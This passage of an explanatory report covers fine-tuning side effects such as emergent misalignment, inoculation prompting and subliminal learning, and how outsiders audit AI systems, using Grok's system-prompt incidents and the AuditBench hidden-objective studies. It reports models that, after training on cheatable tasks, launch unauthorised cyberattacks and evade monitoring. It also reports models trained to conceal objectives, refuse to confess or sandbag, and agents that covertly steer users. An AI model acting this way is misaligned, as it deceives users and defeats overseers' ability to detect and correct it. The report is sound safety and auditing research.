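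In control experiments, models trained on secure code didn't develop the problem, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The researchers therefore think the apparent intent behind the answers matters, as well as their content. Secretly giving a user dangerous code is something a malicious assistant would do, and the model learns to behave like one.

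Betley and colleagues also produced the effect without code, by training on sequences of numbers, many with dark associations, such as 666. The model misbehaved more often when the format of a test question was closer to that of the training examples. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, in their *Inoculation Prompting* paper, even produced some misalignment by training on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. A simple theory about malice doesn't easily explain this, though they suggest that the model still associates such answers with ill intent. Traits can also pass between models through data that seems unrelated to them, according to *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

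Stopping training early doesn't look like a solution. Betley and colleagues measured an open model every ten steps. After about 40 steps, the probabilities it gave to misaligned answers began to separate from those of a model trained on secure code. There was no convenient point at which the model had learned the task and training could safely stop. Pretrained models with no assistant training developed the problem too, so assistant training isn't the only cause.

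Few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but reinforcement learning can accidentally reward similar behavior when a model finds a way to cheat on a task. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers took 80 tasks they knew a large model could cheat on from real training runs and trained the model on them. In simulated tests, the model then launched unauthorized cyberattacks and tried to evade monitoring.

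### Asking for the fault during training

If the same insecure code is harmless when a user asks for it, a developer can add the request to the training prompts and leave it out afterward. This method, called inoculation prompting, improved the restaurant ratings in Wichers and colleagues' experiment.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues showed that an instruction added to the training examples can keep a model from learning one habit while it still learns another. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. A model trained on such answers normally picks up both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered new questions in English and still often used capitals. With an instruction about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal lettering.

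Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. Training lowers the loss for each answer,

−log P(answer | instruction, question; θ),

and the further an answer is from what the model would already have produced, the harder training pushes the weights. Suppose a model would give a Spanish answer to an English question with a probability of 1%. The loss is 4.6 (using natural logarithms), and training can reduce it by making the model speak Spanish in general. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 90%, the loss is only 0.1, and there is little left to learn about Spanish. The capitals are still unexpected, so the model learns those.

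In one experiment that supports this account, the researchers first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although it doesn't mention the language. A similar test with an assistant called Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect.

The instruction to be malicious, which had kept models trained on insecure code well behaved by default, also greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models trained to cheat on tasks or express unpopular tastes. In all three cases, the models still learned the narrow behavior. An instruction of similar length and style that didn't mention the fault gave no protection. Small differences in wording also mattered, and instructions that mentioned malice worked better than those that mentioned only evil.

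Inoculation can have side effects. In GPT-4.1, the instruction about Spanish also made the model learn to use capital letters less well, and the researchers couldn't explain why. A more serious problem is that even a harmless system prompt can bring the trait back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied inoculation and two other remedies, mixing good examples into the data and training on good examples afterward. With all three, models often showed no misalignment on standard tests, but cues from the training data could still trigger it. The remedies usually made misalignment rarer even when those cues were present, so they may still be worth using.

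In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes try to make the trigger impossible to type. They add a new token to the model's vocabulary and train it to stand for the unwanted trait while keeping the rest of the model fixed. They use the token as the training instruction, then delete it before release. In one experiment, they trained a Qwen model on reckless sports advice. When the training instruction was in ordinary English, typing it again after training made 32% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When they used the new token instead and then deleted it, the figure was 0.1%.

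The new version has limits too. In one of the three models Africa and Holmes tested, it also weakened the harmless habit of adding historical background to answers, which they wanted to keep. It failed against harassment and sycophancy. A Qwen model trained to approve users' wrong answers did so 27% of the time with the new token, compared with 30% with no protection and 18% with an English instruction. An attacker with access to the weights could also find strings of text that partly revived the trait in two of the models. The researchers conclude that their method hides a behavior rather than deleting it.

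Reinforcement learning studies have found conflicting results. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated nearly every time when the training instruction was present and almost never when it was removed. But in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models trained with inoculation on coding tasks still cheated 23% to 45% of the time, depending on the system prompt. Without inoculation, the rate was about 50% under the prompt used in training. The studies used different tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

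Anthropic has used inoculation in its commercial models despite these gaps. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* (February 2026) states that the company used the method in its "highest-risk settings" when training Claude Opus 4.6. Although Anthropic had greatly expanded its reinforcement learning, behavior related to cheating was no more common than in earlier models, apart from a moderate increase in overeager actions when the model operated a graphical interface. Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described inoculation as a "backup mitigation" for Claude Mythos Preview.

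These reports show that Anthropic, a leading developer, considers the method useful, but they can't show how much it helped, because Anthropic combined it with several other measures. In one, a model scored each training task for how much it might encourage power-seeking. No task scored above 18 out of 100, and the highest-scoring tasks were math problems whose prompts used inoculation.

### Predicting side effects

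Developers discovered most of these effects by accident or after release. To predict them, developers need evidence from before the main training run, and which evidence is useful depends on how the effect arises.

Anthropic sorts the possible sources of misalignment by whether they would be visible in the data from the later stages of training. A careful reader could spot insecure code, or a task that rewards cheating. Other faults come from the balance of examples that each look fine. For example, Anthropic says a model may learn to refuse too much even if every refusal in its training data is reasonable. Similarly, DALL·E 2's filter removed images of women at a higher rate than images of men, which nobody could have seen by looking at one rejected picture.

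A developer who changes the training data can compare how often different groups and subjects appear before and after the change. OpenAI's caption count took a few minutes and could have alerted developers to the bias before anyone trained a model. The count should also cover combinations, such as women in business, because the overall figures understated the problem.

The developer can check a change to the objective by scoring pairs of answers that differ in only one respect. If a new mix of rewards gives flattering answers higher scores than honest ones, training will probably make the model more flattering. The pairs can also be answers about two people whose words differ only in dialect. The developer has to score them with the complete mix of rewards, because testing each change separately would miss combined effects like the one OpenAI suspected.

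Fine-tuning is harder to predict, because the examples may have nothing in common with the behavior that changes. In a short trial run, tracking the probabilities of bad answers can reveal a drift before the model gives many of them. The test questions should include some in the format of the training data, where Betley and colleagues found the most misalignment. For inoculated models, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt revived the suppressed behavior more strongly the closer its activations were to those produced by the training instruction. Similarity in activations predicted the effect better than similarity in wording alone, so developers can use it to choose test prompts.

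All these checks require the developer to suspect a particular fault. In a stronger test of prediction, developers would write down before training which behaviors they expect to change and by how much. Someone else would choose the list of behaviors, including many that seem irrelevant. The developers would then train several copies with the correction and several without it, and count both the changes they missed and those they wrongly predicted. A method would be of little use if it did no better than guessing that nothing else would change, even if it explained past cases well.

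Current practice falls well short of this. Betley and colleagues call for a science that can predict when and why training will cause misalignment, and acknowledge that much about their results remains unexplained. Anthropic checked Mythos Preview's training tasks in advance and fixed many problems, but it hadn't measured how well the check worked and knew that some faulty tasks had got through.

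## What an outsider can check

Anthropic could search Mythos Preview's training tasks for faults because it had all of them. Regulators, customers and independent researchers usually have much less. When a developer corrects a model, they may want to know what the developer changed, whether that change caused the behavior people see, and whether the change is still in force.

If the invented lender uses separate cut-offs, an auditor with its records can answer all three questions. She can state the rule in one sentence: approve the high band in both groups and 65% of group B's middle band. To see what the rule does, she applies the old and new rules to the same 2,000 scored applications. Group B's approvals rise from 200 to 460, and only the rule differs, so it caused the rise. To check whether the rule is still in force, she counts recent approvals in group B's middle band. If 400 people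 from that band apply and each has a 65% chance of approval, the lender should approve about 260. A count below 241 or above 279 would happen by chance only about one time in twenty. She has to repeat the count because the lender can change the rule in minutes.

Corrections to language models are harder to audit than a cut-off. A prompt is just as easy to read, but to measure its effect, the auditor has to run the same model with and without it. Testing a change to the training data or the objective means training the model twice, which is expensive and requires the data and the training code. One advantage of corrections in the weights is that once a developer has released the weights, it can't alter the copies people have downloaded.

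### Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Its troubles in 2025 show what an outsider can and cannot learn from a system prompt.

In February, users who asked Grok about its reasoning found that it had an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said xAI had reverted the change.

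On May 14, Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa, for which there is no evidence. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, the company did not disclose who had made the change but acknowledged that it had bypassed the review process. xAI promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on "every prompt change" (company statement, quoted by IT-Online).

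xAI's published instructions for Grok gave outsiders a useful clue about its behavior. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added instructions telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The Verge reported the change on July 7. The next day, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames.

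After its own investigation, xAI blamed three lines in Grok's instructions, not the line about political incorrectness that a reader of the published prompt would naturally have suspected. In the statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the company describes running "multiple ablations and experiments", which means removing parts of the instructions and seeing what changes. One of the three lines told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* adds that the update that brought these deprecated instructions back into use was live for 16 hours.

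Removing lines and testing again is the right way to find a cause, and xAI's explanation is plausible, though the line that reporters noticed may also have contributed. An outsider couldn't repeat the experiments without the version of Grok that was running on July 8. Publishing a prompt lets people form hypotheses about a failure, but they need access to the model to test them.

A few days later, users found that Grok 4, a new model, sometimes looked up Musk's views when they asked for its own opinion. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what its maker had said. Someone reading the prompt would have had little reason to expect this. But outsiders could easily see the fix, because xAI published the new prompt, and Willison identified an added line telling Grok to base its responses on "independent analysis".

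A model's answers can also change when its prompt doesn't. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The article suggests xAI may have fine-tuned the model or adjusted its output probabilities. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about such controls.

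### Whether the published prompt is the one in use

Anthropic also publishes system prompts, but they appear incomplete. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) collected 407 prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed, from 62 companies. For five Claude models, they could compare Anthropic's published prompt with a leaked one.

| | Published | Leaked |
|---|---|---|
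| Average length in words | 3,080 | 20,215 |
| Share about safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% |
| Share about tools and how to use them | 17.1% | 57.2% |

In four of the five pairs of leaked and published prompts, the leaked file contained 76% to 94% of the published text word for word, which suggests that the text Anthropic publishes is accurate. Most of the extra material in the leaked files concerns tools. But the average leaked prompt also has an estimated 1,800 words of safety policy, compared with about 1,060 in the average published one, so Anthropic may be leaving out some safety rules too. These figures are rough because the software that sorted the text was right about only 35 of the 48 passages the researchers checked.

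Nobody outside the company can confirm that a leaked prompt is genuine or current. *AISPA* (2026), which presents a method for auditing prompts on behalf of users, relies on leaked prompts and acknowledges this limit. It compared copies from several collections and found that they largely agreed, but they could all be out of date.

An auditor can instead ask the same question repeatedly and check whether the answers change. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. The claim misuses real ideas from evolutionary biology, and most models gave it a low score. They tested the models on public websites and through the API, the interface that software developers use.

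In late October 2025, Grok 4's scores on the web ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Two weeks later, they ranged from 70 to 75. The API average was 25 both times. Between the two tests, Musk shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts, but the researchers found no official documentation of the update. About six months earlier, xAI had promised to let the public review every change.

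By February 2026, the website was running a newer model, Grok 4.1 Fast, which scored the claim 0 in 13 of 15 attempts. A model with the same name averaged 75 through the API. Claude Opus 4.1 also behaved differently, refusing to score the claim in all 15 attempts on the web but giving it 25 every time through the API. Most researchers test only the API, so they may be auditing a different system from the one the public uses.

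The study covers one claim and a small number of attempts, and it can't show which setting caused each difference. It does show that a model's name doesn't reliably identify what is running. Developers' safety reports can also leave the version unclear. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers choose among dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that an auditor can't tell which dated version the scores belong to.

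### A lean that the experts didn't mention

If an auditor can't see the prompt, she might ask the people who work with the model whether it influenced them. A 2026 Anthropic trial suggests their answers would be unreliable. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work for about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. The analysts had to estimate how much an advisory program had helped members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend expanding or ending it.

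Along the way, they made four decisions with no single right answer. For example, they could measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The researchers put this preference in a hidden system prompt, which also told the agent to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

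On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have matched its option 50% of the time, as they would a coin flip. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the alternative (86% versus 14%).

The effect of the lean on the final recommendation was 17 points, which could have been chance. But the agent's leans on the earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This suggests that the agent influenced the conclusion mainly through those earlier decisions, though the researchers call this analysis exploratory.

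When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An auditor who interviewed them would have heard sensible reasons and no mention of a bias, much as the models in the hiring tests never mentioned race in their reasons.

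Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. The analysts may have been persuaded by good arguments, or may not have cared much about a fictional cooperative. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The effect is still hard to dismiss because it is so large.

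Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes another experiment, in which 233 people consulted AI advisors about financial or emotional decisions. Two of the advisors had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and shifted participants' preferences toward it by up to 38 percentage points. In the financial scenarios, 87% and 79% of participants still called these advisors helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral one. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a model, as OpenAI also learned from its trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

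Anyone who read the system prompt in the Anthropic trial would have spotted the lean immediately. *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (Lasser, 2026) suggests that inspecting a company's prompts could become a valuable compliance check for this reason, and warns that values trained into a model are much more opaque. But reading the prompt wouldn't have shown them how strongly it affected the analysts, which the researchers could measure only because they assigned the leans at random.

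### Training data that looks clean

Developers can describe their training data in a document, but few release all of it as the K2 Team did. Even an outsider with complete access might not find where a trait came from, because a model can pick one up from data with no visible trace of it.

Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes their basic experiment. They told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats too, with replies such as "Purrfect!", although cats never appeared in the data. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

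Cloud and colleagues explained it by the student and teacher starting from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument goes like this. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and v the small change that gave the teacher its trait, so the teacher's weights are θ₀ + v. Let J(x) describe how the model's output for an input x responds to small changes in the weights. The teacher's and student's outputs then differ by approximately J(x)v. If training reduces the squared difference between them, one step changes the student's weights by

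η J(x)ᵀJ(x)v,

where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and v is η‖J(x)v‖², which can't be negative. Copying the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore tends to move the student toward the teacher's trait. The argument doesn't apply if the two models start from different weights, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that did.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this condition more thoroughly in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They gave small teacher models a favorite animal and trained student models on number lists the teachers had written, using many combinations of settings. They also trained control students on numbers from models without the preference. The table shows how many students gave the animal's name a higher probability than every control did, and the median increase among those students.

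| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

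The teacher and student don't have to share starting weights, training data, size or architecture, but the effect is far stronger when they are the same model. The preference also transferred when the researchers trained all of a student's weights, so the transfer doesn't depend on LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small set of added weights. Most of these models had only 160 million weights, and longer training made the students worse at predicting ordinary text, so the percentages can't be applied directly to commercial models.

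Part of the signal was simply how often each number appeared. The researchers replaced the teacher's lists with numbers in random order that appeared as often as the teacher's first numbers did. These lists still transferred 40% to 92% of the preference in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. An auditor could compare such frequencies with those from an unmodified model, but she would first have to suspect the numbers.

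In a second experiment, the student wrote its own continuations of ordinary text, and the teacher supplied only the probabilities it would have given to each next token. The student learned to match those probabilities and again picked up the preference. An auditor who read all the training text would have found nothing from the teacher, because the trait came in through the training objective. Shang and colleagues used the same kind of training to pass on SafeLM's safe behavior, so a developer who wants one of a teacher's traits may also get others.

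Testing the student for the teacher's known traits isn't a complete safeguard. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that a student can acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a search that doesn't require naming the trait in advance. It compares the changes that several of the teacher's datasets make to a student's weights. Changes specific to each task should largely cancel out in the average, while a trait present in every dataset should remain. This assumes that the trait is about equally strong in each dataset and isn't needed for the tasks.

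An outsider should ask where synthetic data came from as well as what it contains. Training on a list of numbers is much riskier if the list came from a modified copy of the model being trained than if it came from an unrelated model.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Training rewards affect a model's weights but can't be read from them. Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the hospital algorithm's target. An auditor without such access has to infer what training rewarded from what the model does.

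In a 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how training scored its answers and to conceal that objective. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another exercise, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only give models inputs and read the outputs failed to identify which models were deliberately underperforming on tests.

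Such exercises are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't take part again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a test for AI auditors. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favoring Russia's interests. They taught each behavior either with conversations that demonstrated it or with documents that described it. They also trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in all.

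An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The most helpful tools let the agent question the target in unusual ways, using many varied prompts written by another model.

| Added tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
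| Having the target continue plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the target's answer | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's internal state toward honesty | 22.3% |

Letting the target write the user's messages can expose its training data. Some of the models praised everything that researchers from Anthropic showed them but behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent had such a model play the user, the model often claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test. With this tool, the agent identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of these models, but rarely with chat alone.

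Tools that examined or changed the model's internal state did less well than the best prompting tools. Steering toward honesty even made audits worse, because steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. An outsider may therefore not need the weights to run a useful audit, but would need more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window allows.

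The results depended heavily on how the researchers trained the target. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and then on examples of answers that didn't confess. It succeeded only 22.2% of the time on models trained on demonstrations and then with a method that also penalized confessions. So a developer who wanted to hide a behavior could make an audit much harder by changing the training objective.

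Allowing ten guesses per run is generous, since a real auditor would have to know which guess was right. The researchers taught each behavior deliberately and narrowly, which may also make it easier to find than an accidental fault. On the other hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and a stronger investigator might find more.

Finding a behavior such as flattery also doesn't show whether documents, demonstrations or rewards produced it. Comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning can help. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which this comparison identified the subject of the fine-tuning data better than prompting did. But the auditor needs both versions of the model, and few developers release an earlier version for every correction they make.

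### What governments ask developers to disclose

The US government requires the language models it buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The rules come from a December 2025 memo by the White House budget office (OMB), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which carries out an executive order against "woke AI". The memo doesn't apply to national security systems. Federal agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

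The memo requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report problems, and a summary document about the model, system or data. The summary often describes the training process, but the memo doesn't require details about any particular correction. The minimum list doesn't include the system prompt.

An agency that wants more may ask about each layer. For training, it can ask what the developer did that would affect how factual the model's answers are, which could cover changes to the data or the objective. For the finished model, it can ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and any controls a reseller has added. It can also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. The memo tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as weights, where practicable, so an agency would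 usually have to rely on the vendor's account of what training did.

The neutrality rule bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". On a plain reading, a slanted instruction in a prompt that users can see might be acceptable, but the same slant trained into the weights would be harder to excuse.

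Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts little scrutiny. Agencies should add the requirements to existing contracts where practicable, and before extending them at the latest.

The EU's AI Act puts more emphasis on data, requiring providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. An outsider can use this summary to see what kinds of sources a model was trained on. The summary isn't designed to show which examples a filter removed or to reveal a preference hidden in a list of numbers, and it doesn't cover the system prompt.

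Documents written at the time of purchase or release also go out of date. The American memo advises agencies to consider asking for updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features or components, but doesn't make this part of the minimum. Grok's deprecated instructions were live for only 16 hours, so a vendor could make and reverse a change like that between two disclosures.
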